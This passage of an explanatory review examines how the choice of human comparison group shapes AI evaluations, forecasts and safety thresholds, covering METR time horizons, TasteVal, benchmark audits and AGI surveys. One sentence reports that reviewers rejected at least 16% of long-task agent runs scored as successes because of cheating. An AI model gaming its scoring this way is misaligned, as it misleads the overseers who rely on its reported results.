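The times also depend on how well people know the code. Kwa and colleagues took several real jobs from one of METR's own software projects and timed both the project's maintainers, who already knew the code, and outside contractors like those who supplied the main baselines. The paper reports that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers, but it has times from both groups for only four jobs. The last column below is calculated from the published times.

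| Job | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix an error caused by a missing folder | 5 min | 81 min | 16 | 76 min |
| Correct the weighting in a statistical method | 20 min | 113 min | 6 | 93 min |
| One part of a larger issue | 5 min | 69 min | 14 | 64 min |
| Add comments to ten files | 5 min | 93 min | 19 | 88 min |

The contractor's work on the second job still needed changes before the maintainers could use it, so the true ratio for that job is probably higher. The contractor did a slightly different version of the third job.

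If contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on every job, one that took a maintainer 30 minutes would take a contractor between 2.5 and 9 hours. An AI that completed it could then count as succeeding at a half-hour task or a nine-hour one, depending on whose time was used. A 12-hour horizon based on contractors' times would shrink to between 40 minutes and 2.4 hours with maintainers' times.

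But the four jobs fit a fixed delay at least as well as a fixed ratio. The ratio varies by a factor of three, while the contractors' extra time is always roughly 80 minutes. They may need an hour or so to find their way around unfamiliar code, whatever the job. In that case the 30-minute job would take them about 110 minutes, and the 12-hour horizon would shrink only to about 10 hours and 40 minutes. Four jobs, three of them five-minute ones, are too few to show which pattern is right. Timing both groups on jobs that take maintainers a full day would help, because the two patterns predict very different times for those jobs.

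AI agents did about as well on these jobs as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would suggest. Adding the comments took a maintainer less than five minutes, yet the 2024 models never fully succeeded in about 30 attempts. That failure looks strange for a five-minute task but normal for one that takes an hour and a half. However, the contractors often didn't know the project's tools, whereas the models knew the tools but struggled to work within a large body of code.

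The choice of people can affect the apparent speed of progress as well as the horizon. Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis on *SWE-bench Verified*, a set of real software problems with time estimates for engineers who had a few hours' experience of the code. The contractors took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes on four problems estimated to take less than 15 minutes, but their times on two problems in the one-to-four-hour range were close to the estimates.

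Weaker models had much shorter horizons on *SWE-bench Verified* than on METR's own tasks, but stronger models did not. Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of 0.8 minutes on *SWE-bench Verified* and 6.4 minutes on METR's tasks. For OpenAI's o1, the figures were 51 and 39 minutes. The horizon therefore grew about 60-fold between the two models on *SWE-bench Verified*, but only sixfold on METR's tasks. The tasks differ too, but Kwa and colleagues think the underestimated times on easy problems explain part of the faster trend on *SWE-bench Verified*.

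### Current horizons

Horizons have grown much longer since that paper. METR's estimate for GPT-5, released in August 2025, was 2 hours and 17 minutes. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, added in February 2026, is about 12 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026), down from about 14.5 hours before METR corrected a mistake in its analysis. Metavert also gives a doubling time of about 129 days for models since 2023. The original paper gave about seven months for 2019 to early 2025.

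METR's tasks have not kept up with improvements in AI models. Most of the tasks used in the original calculation took contractors eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The page gives no horizon for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7, and models have improved a great deal since those two. Measuring a horizon of several days precisely for one of the latest models would require harder tasks and people willing to spend days on each.

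Cheating adds to the uncertainty. Metavert reports that, on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs that had been scored as successes.

METR recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take two hours for a new employee or freelancer, rather than for someone who already knows the project. It adds that its times are probably too long for experts doing equivalent work in their own jobs. Overly long times make AI look better, while leaving out failed attempts makes it look worse, and nobody has measured whether the two effects cancel out.

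The tasks also have clear instructions and software can score them, whereas real work often involves other people and unclear goals. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take 90 minutes to three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that an agent has an even chance on every two-hour task.

### Developers who won't work without AI

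In 2025 METR also ran a randomised trial that avoided the choice between contractors and maintainers by comparing the same developers with and without AI. It recruited 16 experienced developers to work on open-source projects they already knew well, and randomly decided for each of 246 tasks whether they could use AI. The developers took 19% longer when they could use it, although they believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster.

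The 19% slowdown is consistent with the growing time horizons. The developers knew their own code, so they had less to gain from a tool that performs like a capable newcomer. They may also have spent time checking and correcting its work, which time horizons don't measure. They used tools from early 2025, and newer ones are far better, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

METR tried to keep the experiment up to date, but in February 2026 it reported a new selection problem. Some developers were declining to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Random assignment can't correct this, since it only balances the tasks of people who agree to join.

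Suppose half of all developers save 40% of their time with AI and the other half save nothing, so the average saving is 20%. If everyone who saves time refuses to work without AI, even a perfectly run trial of the remaining developers will find no benefit. A similar bias arises if developers join but withhold the tasks on which AI helps them most. As the tools improve, more people become unwilling to work without them, which makes the problem worse. The group who can supply a human baseline without AI may therefore become smaller and less typical.

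### The best expert on each task

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compares AI with human experts at designing experiments and interpreting the results. The 24 experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two of them attempted each of eight AI research tasks, and the best attempt on each task became the human baseline.

The experts and the models worked under similar conditions. Each described experiments to the same AI coding agent, which wrote and ran the code, so programming skill mattered little. Each had up to 120 hours to work and 40 hours of computation on one specialised chip. The experts got 4 to 16 paid hours to read up on the field before they started, but they could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results.

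Jaffe and Sherburn report a *compute multiplier*, which is the computation the expert needed to reach a given score divided by the computation the model needed. If the expert needed 20 hours of computation and the model needed 10, the multiplier is 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. On average, its runs cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts' runs.

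This baseline is hard to beat because it combines the best results of different people, as the ARC Prize Foundation's "best first-run" figure does, while the model's multiplier is an average over six runs per task. The model would probably have done even better against a typical expert.

Two or three people per task is a small sample, and one more expert could easily have raised the baseline on some tasks. The confidence interval comes from resampling tasks and runs, so it doesn't reflect how results would vary with a different group of experts. The multiplier also ignores the computation the model uses for its own reasoning. It therefore supports a claim that Opus 5.5 uses experiments more efficiently than the best of a few experts on tasks like these. The tasks give quick feedback and are easy to score. The researchers also chose the problems in advance, so the benchmark does not test whether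 a model can find a problem worth solving.

The result also depends on which statistic is used. Since December 2025, the compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months. Their final scores relative to the expert baseline have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Both trends are based on the same experts and runs. The compute multiplier matters more to a laboratory short of computing power, while the final score matters more to someone who mainly wants the best result.

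## Audits of human samples and proposed standards

Jaffe and Sherburn describe their experts' backgrounds, working conditions and pay, but many researchers who publish a human baseline give much less detail. Wei and colleagues drew up a checklist from research on measurement and AI evaluation and used it to review 115 human baselines. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026), which Kevin Wei also worked on, summarises the problems that review documented. Samples were small or chosen for convenience, meaning they consisted of whoever was easiest to recruit, such as the researchers' own students or colleagues. People and models answered different questions, and researchers left out estimates of uncertainty.

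Two other reviews show how common these gaps are. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences up to 2024. Only 32.4% included a comparison with a human baseline, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *HumanVQA* found 49 human baselines in 101 reports on image-understanding benchmarks, but for 28 of them the reports don't give the number of participants.

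Details missing from a study can determine whether a model beats people, though their absence doesn't prove that the study was careless. In the experiment that accompanies the *HumanVQA* audit, 100 people recruited online answered questions about images. They got 66.9% right when they saw each image for 80 milliseconds before reading the question, and 81.0% when they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked. Of 20 models, 13 beat the first score and six beat the second. The same people took part in both conditions, so even a full description of the sample would not have been enough to determine which models were better than humans.

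For V\*, a test of spotting small details in large images, the published human score is 98.95%. The *HumanVQA* participants never averaged more than 60.6%, even with only two answers to choose from, perhaps because they couldn't zoom in. The published score shows that people can do the task, which is all the V\* researchers wanted to show, but it is a poor guide to how well people do when they can't enlarge the image.

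### "Superhuman" language scores in 2023

Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, traced where the human scores on popular language tests came from. On SuperGLUE, one set of these tests, the best programs beat the human baseline on six of ten tasks. But the programs answered every test question, while people answered only a sample on most tasks, often 100 questions. On BoolQ, a yes-or-no reading test, people scored 89.0% and five leading programs scored between 90.5% and 92.4%. A score from 100 questions has a margin of error of about six points, so the programs' lead could be due to which questions the people happened to get.

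The human scores were also calculated differently. For BoolQ, five workers voted on each answer, and only workers who had scored at or above the median in training could take part. For WiC, a test of word meanings, the human score was an average over individuals. If five people are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority vote is right 94% of the time, so the same people could produce very different baselines.

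Pay ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour where researchers reported it. Declerck and colleagues suspect that low pay helped the programs on the worst-paid task, though they didn't test this. They found no real evidence of superhuman performance, but concluded that nobody could claim the opposite either. Models have improved greatly since then. By early 2026, according to Romero and colleagues, the best scored 85–88% on a set of PhD-level science questions on which experts average about 70%.

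Declerck and colleagues want benchmark makers to report how many people took part, how they were recruited, and their nationality, languages, expertise and hourly pay. They also recommend publishing each person's answers so that readers can calculate the best, worst and average scores. The table of scores from Cicero's league shows how useful this can be, because readers can recalculate Cicero's rank with or without the people who played only one game.

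### What to report about the people

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, which cites Wei and colleagues throughout its section on human baselines, expects developers to report at least the number of participants and their qualifications. A developer that calls participants experts must state their field and their education or experience. For full credit, the developer must also explain how it recruited them and disclose likely biases, for instance if all the experts came from one research group.

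Ideally, researchers choose the sample size with a power calculation, which estimates how many people they need to detect a difference of a given size. Suppose they know an AI system's average score precisely and want to compare it with the human average. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of *d* standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level, they need roughly

*n* = (2.8/*d*)² + 2

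people. This gives about 10 people for a difference of one standard deviation, 33 for half of one and 198 for a fifth of one. A dozen experts are enough to reveal a large lead but will often miss a modest one.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to three developers' reports published before it existed. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with other Gemini models on six chemistry and biology tests. Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications. Gemini beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. This comparison is much more informative than one that shows only improvement over earlier Gemini models.

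Reed and colleagues acknowledge that one of those comparisons is unfair to the experts. On a virology test, Gemini had to pick one correct answer, while the experts had to identify all the correct ones. OpenAI's o3 scored 59% on an early single-answer version of that test and 44% on the harder version. A report that fills a gap with a human score copied from another paper can therefore mislead readers.

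### Checking one claim

The table applies the main questions about the sample to Jaffe and Sherburn's claim that Claude Opus 5.5 exceeds their expert baseline, with a compute multiplier of 2.3.

| Question | Answer | Effect on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| How many people? | 24 for eight tasks, or about three per task | On average, the best of three people outperforms three-quarters of the group they come from |
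| Experts in what? | Research directly related to their task | The baseline does not come from people working outside their field |
| Where had they worked? | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, NVIDIA, Microsoft Research, the University of Oxford and elsewhere | They did not all come from one research group, but they may be stronger than typical AI researchers |
| Did the model do the same tasks? | It refused one of the eight | On the seven shared tasks, its multiplier is 2.25 instead of 2.30, so the refusal hardly matters |

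The evidence does not support a claim that the model beats the world's best AI researchers, because no one tried to find them for the study.

### Which people to sample

Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education because they want to capture the full range of human ability, which requires sampling widely. They also want to predict how systems will perform in real situations, which often require knowledge that people acquire by adulthood and through schooling.

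They would compare a system with this sample on ten mental faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition, and treat a score below the median on any of them as a significant weakness. Only one person in 11 would score above the median on all ten if the scores were normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, and only one in 1,024 if the scores were independent. A system with no such weakness is therefore more consistent than a typical person, which matters if researchers are to base a definition of general intelligence on this sample.

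Romero and colleagues would include everyone. They object that AI researchers tend to rely on graduate students, collaborators or online workers, and that even large educational tests underrepresent much of the world. Their scale depends on *p*, the share of the world's population that could answer a question correctly:

*L* = −log₁₀ *p*

On a logarithmic scale, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, and a question that one person in a hundred can answer is at level 2. The base of the logarithm is then adjusted for different abilities. Such a scale could outlast any particular benchmark because researchers could place new questions on it without testing new people.

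Nobody has tested a random sample of humanity, so Romero and colleagues ask language models to estimate *p* from the results of narrower groups. They checked the method by having models predict a whole sample's results from those of a subgroup. On one set of reasoning tests, the predictions were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, while using the subgroup's own results as the estimate was off by about 7.

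On an international school test, the predictions were off by 12 to 16 points. They had a correlation of about 0.5 to 0.7 with the true results, compared with about 0.83 for the subgroups' unadjusted results, so the models' adjustments seem to have made the predictions worse. Extrapolating to the whole world is even harder, because most of the target population never took the test. For now, these estimates are too uncertain to settle a close comparison between AI and people.

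Both populations are too broad for specialist tasks. Most adults could not begin one of Jaffe and Sherburn's research tasks, so outperforming them would be weak evidence that a model can help a laboratory. *STREAM (ChemBio)* prefers experts for chemistry and biology tests because their performance is a widely recognised mark of high competence.

Comparing a system with qualified people doesn't guarantee a demanding test. *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive* (Collins, 2024) shows this with an experiment by Ayers and colleagues, who gave ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, 195 medical questions that physicians had answered on Reddit. Evaluators rated 78% of ChatGPT's answers good or very good, against 22% of the physicians'. Collins found that the physicians' answers averaged 52 words, against 211 for ChatGPT's, and that some were curt. The result was good evidence about free advice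 on a forum, but weak evidence about what the same physicians would tell patients in a clinic. Models have improved a lot since then, but the choice between forum and clinic answers would affect a new comparison too.

Collins also notes that people who debate whether AI should replace doctors often imagine an ideal doctor, while researchers measure real ones. A hospital deciding whether to use an AI system needs to compare it with the hospital's own doctors. Comparing it with the best doctors would show whether it could improve on the best care available.

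There is a similar case for testing models against the best available researchers, because a laboratory that already employs excellent people gains little from knowing that a model beats average ones. Comparison with strong experts can also reveal what a model does badly. In the runs that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest people used their first experiment to measure how much results varied by chance, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment to check the result.

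These choices conflict mainly when someone says "human-level" without specifying which humans. Researchers can avoid relying on one group by testing several and reporting each group's results separately, as Hackenburg and colleagues did for persuasion. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a test of language models' cognitive abilities, does this with high-school students, PhD students and IT engineers. Each group has only 12 people, so the test can show large differences between groups but not small ones.

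### Cost, size and age

Expert samples can be expensive. An expert's run in Jaffe and Sherburn's study cost $9,123 on average, including salary at $119 an hour and the costs of running the experiments, while a run by Opus 5.5 cost $282. If each of the 24 experts did one run, the human baseline cost about $219,000. With nine experts per task, the best would outperform 90% of comparable experts on average, but that would take 72 runs and cost about $657,000. *AwarenessBench* paid its participants only $70 each for a test that took up to about five hours.

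A small sample can still support a modest claim. One successful person shows that a task is humanly possible, which is all the V\* researchers needed. The table covers claims about what share of a group a system would beat. For each share, it gives the smallest random sample that would put the whole 95% confidence interval at or above that share, assuming the system beats everyone in the sample.

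| Claim | People needed |
|---|---|
| The system beats at least half of the group | 6 |
| It beats at least 90% | 36 |
| It beats at least 99% | 368 |

Researchers can afford six experts for many tasks, and it is often useful to claim that an AI beats at least half of such experts. But these figures assume random sampling, and a larger sample doesn't correct for biased recruitment. Thirty-six colleagues from one laboratory may reveal less about a profession than six of its members chosen at random.

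Romero and colleagues point out that a baseline also loses its value when researchers replace a benchmark with a harder one. Even when the tasks stay the same, people's abilities and tools change, which is one reason for the dispute over ForecastBench's 2024 forecasts. *STREAM (ChemBio)* argues that human performance is at least a steadier reference point than the latest AI models.

An old result still accurately describes the people tested, at the time they were tested. The participants in *AwarenessBench* could not use AI. Their scores will still show what they could do without it in 2026, but may soon be a poor guide to how well people who use AI every day perform.

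## Which humans AI forecasts and safety thresholds name

Forecasts of when AI will match people depend on the comparison group, just as test results do. Many concern *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), roughly an AI system that can do most of the mental work people do. Definitions of AGI differ in which people they compare AI to, and so do safety thresholds, the capability levels at which AI companies plan extra precautions.

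### Skilled adults and well-educated adults

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a scale called "Levels of AGI", which *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces. A "competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" system the 90th and a "virtuoso" system the 99th. Comparing systems with skilled adults rather than all adults makes these levels much harder to reach. If only one adult in twenty can do a task at all, the median skilled adult is at the 97.5th percentile of all adults.

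*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The comparison is with one such adult, not the combined knowledge of all well-educated adults, and it excludes physical skills and specialised job knowledge. An AI could therefore meet the definition without being able to do a surgeon's or an engineer's job.

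The score gives equal weight to ten abilities, such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. Much stronger models have appeared since.

A score of 57% is a share of the listed abilities, not a percentile rank among people. The sample questions ask for the shape of a sulphur tetrafluoride molecule and the role of Iran's Guardian Council. Many well-educated adults would miss both, so a real adult might score well below 100%. Burnell and colleagues avoid this problem by proposing to test an actual sample of adults, though their minimum of an upper secondary education probably sets a lower bar.

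*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares several kinds of AGI definition, rates this one highly for specifying its human group. It also points out that the definition doesn't state whether an AI qualifies if it performs well only when someone prompts it.

### What the surveys asked

Surveys of AI researchers have used at least four human comparators. Müller and Bostrom ran their survey in 2012 and 2013, and *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reproduces the questionnaire. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) quotes the question Oren Etzioni sent to 193 fellows of an AI society. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers.

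| Survey | Humans named | What the AI must do |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | "a typical human" | Carry out most professions at least as well |
| Etzioni | "the best human brains" | Be much smarter in practically every field |
| 2019 survey | "the median human paid to do that task in 2019" | Do better on more than 90% of economically relevant tasks |
| 2023 survey | "human workers" | Do every task better and more cheaply |

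If "a typical human" is read literally, an AI could match one at surgery without being able to operate, since most people can't. Respondents presumably pictured a typical surgeon, but the question didn't specify that. "Human workers" is also vague, because it could mean average workers or the best ones. The 2019 wording is the clearest because it specifies the statistic, limits the comparison to people paid for the task, and fixes the year, so the bar does not rise as workers get better tools.

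Differences in wording can shift forecasts by decades even when the comparison group stays the same, so comparing dates across surveys may not show how much the choice of group matters. Grace and colleagues asked one group of respondents when machines would outperform human workers at every task, and another when they would do so in every occupation. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations, although both questions compared machines with the same humans.

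The researchers also asked about tasks in two ways. Respondents who gave probabilities for fixed years put the date with a 50% chance 34 years away, while those who gave years for fixed probabilities put it 17 years away. Because the question format can shift forecasts this much, a gap between two surveys is weak evidence about the effect of their human comparison groups.

The 2023 survey also asked about 39 specific milestones, many of which name a human comparison group, such as the "median human clothing store employee" for folding laundry, the best players for StarCraft, and someone fluent in both languages but "unskilled at translation" for translation. None of these questions isolates the effect of the choice of group. For example, one Atari question names professional testers and another names novices, but the novice question also covers only half the games and limits the AI to 20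 minutes of practice. A future survey could ask two randomly assigned sets of respondents the same question, changing only "median worker" to "best worker".

### When AI would beat the superforecasters

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, used a much more specific comparison group, superforecasters. In its fifth wave, published on 23 February 2026, participants predicted when AI would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public.

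In a blog post, the institute called superforecasters "the most bullish group on automated forecasting progress". Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objected that many of them expected an early AI win for reasons that had little to do with forecasting skill. They cited the old human baseline, the data-heavy questions and the large number of AI entries. On the last point, one respondent wrote that "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance". If 20 systems each had an independent 10% chance of a lucky pass, at least one would pass 88% of the time. Real entries answer many of the same questions and often use similar models, so their lucky passes are less independent and the true effect is smaller.

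The institute correctly reported that superforecasters gave the earliest median date. The blog post also mentioned that people disagreed about the milestone's significance, but it left out their reasons, which were in the full report. Good Judgment was right that readers needed those reasons, because a superforecaster could expect AI to win this contest in 2028 and still expect people to make better forecasts on unfamiliar geopolitical questions.

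Five months later, the Forecasting Research Institute announced likely parity, which Good Judgment disputed. Parity fell short of a win, so the LEAP question remained open, but even the most optimistic group had probably underestimated the pace of progress. A straight-line extrapolation of language models' improvement, which the Forecasting Research Institute had made in October 2025, did better. It projected parity for late 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

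### The best coders and researchers

The AI Futures Project, which produced the AI 2027 scenario, forecasts a series of milestones that compare AI with some of the strongest people in a field. The definitions below come from AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

| Milestone | Comparison with people |
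|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Does coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's top coder, with 30 times as many copies as the company has researchers |
| Automated Coder | Can replace an AI company's entire coding staff |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would choose it over "the best human researchers in the world with no AIs" |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | At least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
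| Artificial superintelligence | Twice as far above the best humans as they are above the median professional |

The first two milestones concern coding but compare AI with different people. The superhuman coder must far outpace one exceptional person. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes the Automated Coder as the point where a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A company might make that choice because AI is fast and cheap, even if its best engineer still wrote better code.

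The definition of superintelligence magnifies the effect of the pool's size because it places superintelligence three times as far above the median professional as the best person is. If skill is normally distributed, superintelligence is about 7.5 standard deviations above the median in a profession of 100 people and 9.7 in one of 1,000. A forecaster who pictures the larger profession therefore sets a considerably higher threshold under the same definition.

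### How far the comparator moves a date

One published forecast uses both the median researcher and the best researchers as benchmarks for AI. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues adjusted their model to match an estimate that AI was already speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. In the typical simulation, AI had matched the median researcher's *research taste*, or skill at choosing and interpreting experiments, by September 2026. The model's median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher, the milestone based on the best researchers, was February 2027. Changing the benchmark from the median researcher to the best therefore makes the date about five months later.

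New evidence moved the forecasts much more. In December 2025, Eli Lifland's median date for the Automated Coder was mid-2032, according to the AI Futures Project. Less than a year later, he and his co-authors all expected the more demanding Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown.

The five-month figure depends on how fast AI is improving. If an AI starts at the human median and the target person is *z* standard deviations above it, the time to reach that person is

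*T* = *z*/*r*

where *r* is the AI's improvement per year in the same units. The AI Futures Project's model has research taste improving by 3 standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace, according to ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*. At that rate, an AI would go from the median to the best of 1,000 researchers, a distance of about 3.2 standard deviations, in about 13 months, or under eight if progress were 1.7 times as fast. At half a standard deviation per year, it would take six and a half years.

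ronbodkin argues that the slower rate suits one part of research taste, judging whether a gain on a test will carry over to real use. Such judgments are hard to measure and therefore hard to train. Using the slower rate for that part alone moves the model's date for Top-Expert-Dominating AI from June 2027 to February 2029. Readers who accept this argument should care more about which experts a forecast names.

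The choice of human comparison group also affects when AI would pass humans at measured rates of progress. Suppose the world's best researcher would need half as much computation as the experts Jaffe and Sherburn tested to get the same results. At the recent doubling time of about three months, leading models would pass that researcher about three months after passing the tested experts. At the 14-month doubling time between 2023 and December 2025, the delay would have been more than a year.

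The choice of human comparison group also affects forecasts based on METR's time horizons. Suppose horizons double every 129 days and a forecaster is predicting when AI will complete a month-long task. If project maintainers are always 5 to 18 times as fast as outside contractors, using the maintainers' times delays the predicted date by 10 to 18 months. If contractors instead take about 80 minutes longer than maintainers regardless of the task's length, the delay is negligible for a month-long task.

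All these calculations stay within one field. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects to treating the step from the best AI researchers to the best experts in everything as just another milestone. People who expect slow progress often argue that AI will need hard-to-collect data from other fields, and evidence of faster AI research at Anthropic does not address this. Tadepalli has not decided how serious that obstacle is, but it is a good reason to keep separate dates for AI research and for all expert work, even if AI goes from average to best quickly within each field.

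### From beginner to champion

AI has often taken decades to pass through the range of human ability. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) gives about 49 years from beginner to superhuman play. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) gives more than 30 years, and Korzekwa (2020) gives about 21 for StarCraft. The exception is ImageNet, a test of recognising objects in photographs, where programs went from an untrained person's level to a trained person's in three years (AI Impacts, 2020).

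These histories count against an older expectation that AI would overtake the weakest and strongest humans at nearly the same time. The LessWrong post *where the falling einstein meets the rising mouse* reports that its writer found the argument for this convincing before seeing the data.

Whether a forecast of "human-level chess" was right could easily depend on which player the forecaster meant. AI Impacts puts beginners at an Elo rating of about 800 and the highest human rating at 2882. Programs gained about 42 points a year on average as they crossed that range. At that pace, they would need almost 12 years to get from 2000, the rating of a strong club player, to the 2500 required of a grandmaster.

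Recent crossings have been much faster:

| Task | From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner | Superhuman | About 49 years |
| Go | Beginner | Superhuman | More than 30 years |
| StarCraft | Beginner | Superhuman | About 21 years |
| ImageNet | Untrained person | Trained person | 3 years |
| Informatics olympiad | 49th percentile of contestants | Above the top student | 2 years |
| ForecastBench | Public median | Likely parity with the superforecaster median | 9 to 21 months |

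The forecasting figure is a range because language models passed the public's median forecast sometime between about October 2024 and October 2025, and the parity announcement came in July 2026. The olympiad figure covers the period from OpenAI's entry in 2024 to NVIDIA's unofficial entry in 2026.

The last two rows cover less of the human range than the first three. The olympiad's middle contestants are already among the best young programmers in their countries, and both forecasting scores come from combining many people's answers. Part of the difference in speed therefore comes from starting the timing at a higher human level. The recent cases also include only crossings that AI has completed. A task on which AI passed beginners in 2024 but is still far from champions has no crossing time yet, and leaving out such tasks makes the typical crossing look faster than it is.

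Even so, the change in pace seems real, at least for tasks that a computer can score. On those tasks, choosing a champion rather than a typical professional as the comparison may now move a forecast date by only months. There is less reason to expect such a small shift for physical work. Researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues in 2023 estimated that AI would have an even chance of being able to wire a new house within 17 years, longer than for 35 of the other 38 milestones.

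### People in safety thresholds

AI companies' safety frameworks use human groups to describe dangers. The examples below paraphrase OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as it stood in May 2025. Companies revise these documents often, so later versions may use different comparison groups.

| Threshold in 2025 | People named | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
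| OpenAI, biological and chemical, "High" | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Many more people could make known weapons |
| OpenAI, biological and chemical, "Critical" | Experts | They could develop highly dangerous new weapons |
| Anthropic, higher weapons threshold | State programmes with expert teams | Governments could build worse weapons, or build them sooner |
| Anthropic, AI research | An entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic | AI could do research work that now needs staff |
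| OpenAI, self-improvement, "High" | A mid-career research engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher | AI development could speed up |
| OpenAI, self-improvement, "Critical" | A research scientist whom the AI surpasses | AI could improve itself without people |

The weapons thresholds name the people the AI would help. Helping novices is dangerous because there are so many of them. If one person in a million wanted to cause mass harm, a group of 10,000 experts would probably include no such person, while 20 million people with some scientific training would include about 20. Experts are fewer but can already make known weapons, so the concern is that AI would help them create something worse.

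A model can cross the novice threshold without outperforming any expert, because a novice may only need explanations of things experts already know. But a model that beats experts on a written test may be of little use to a novice who can't carry out its instructions in a laboratory. Testing for this threshold therefore requires comparing novices who have the model with novices who don't.

The research thresholds compare AI with the researchers it could replace or surpass. An AI that matches an entry-level researcher could greatly increase how much research a company can do, since the company can run many copies of it. If an AI is better than every human researcher, the people responsible for checking its work may no longer be able to judge it. A sample of recent recruits would be enough to test for the entry-level threshold, but testing whether an AI surpasses every researcher requires the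 strongest researchers available.

Anthropic's comparison group is also more selective than "entry-level" suggests, because the company can hire unusually capable beginners. The standard could rise or fall with the company's recruitment, even if the policy's wording stayed the same. OpenAI used fixed dates for two of its baselines, comparing help for novices with the tools available in 2021 and help for its own researchers with their work in 2024. Without a fixed date, a company could compare each model with people who already had the previous one, and a series of small improvements might never count as a large one.

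For cyberattacks, OpenAI's 2025 thresholds described the targets instead of a human group. A model reached "High" if, for instance, it could automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended systems. This suits the threat, because an attack has to overcome a particular target's defences, whether or not a human could. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has also graded cyber tasks by the people who could do them, from apprentices to experts with more than ten years' experience. Those grades make it easier to see whose work a model could take over, but they don't measure whether it could break into a particular company's systems.

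## Effects on perceived risk and policy

A company that names a group of people in a safety threshold is guessing how much danger an AI would add by matching or helping them. One survey quantified a guess of this kind. There is much less evidence on how the choice of comparison group affects public fear or government policy.

### Matching a top team of virologists

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters with strong records to estimate the probability of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. Both groups then gave new estimates assuming AI had reached various capabilities by early 2026.

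The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year. That estimate rose to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about why laboratory experiments have gone wrong. The generalists gave similar answers. Most participants didn't expect AI to reach this milestone until after 2030. But when the researchers and SecureBio, a non-profit that helped create the test, tested current models, they found that OpenAI's o3 had matched the team by April 2025, within months of the survey.

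The fivefold increase is a forecast about an imagined situation, so it doesn't show how much the real news frightened anyone. AI that reached the milestone by early 2026 would also have been improving faster than most participants expected, and they may have assumed it would have other dangerous abilities.

In answer to another question, the median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. This was slightly lower than the risk if AI matched the virologists on the test, even though making a virus is much closer to causing an epidemic than answering questions about experiments is. The medians are too uncertain for their order to mean much, but the experts apparently took a high score as a sign that AI could give people real help in a laboratory.

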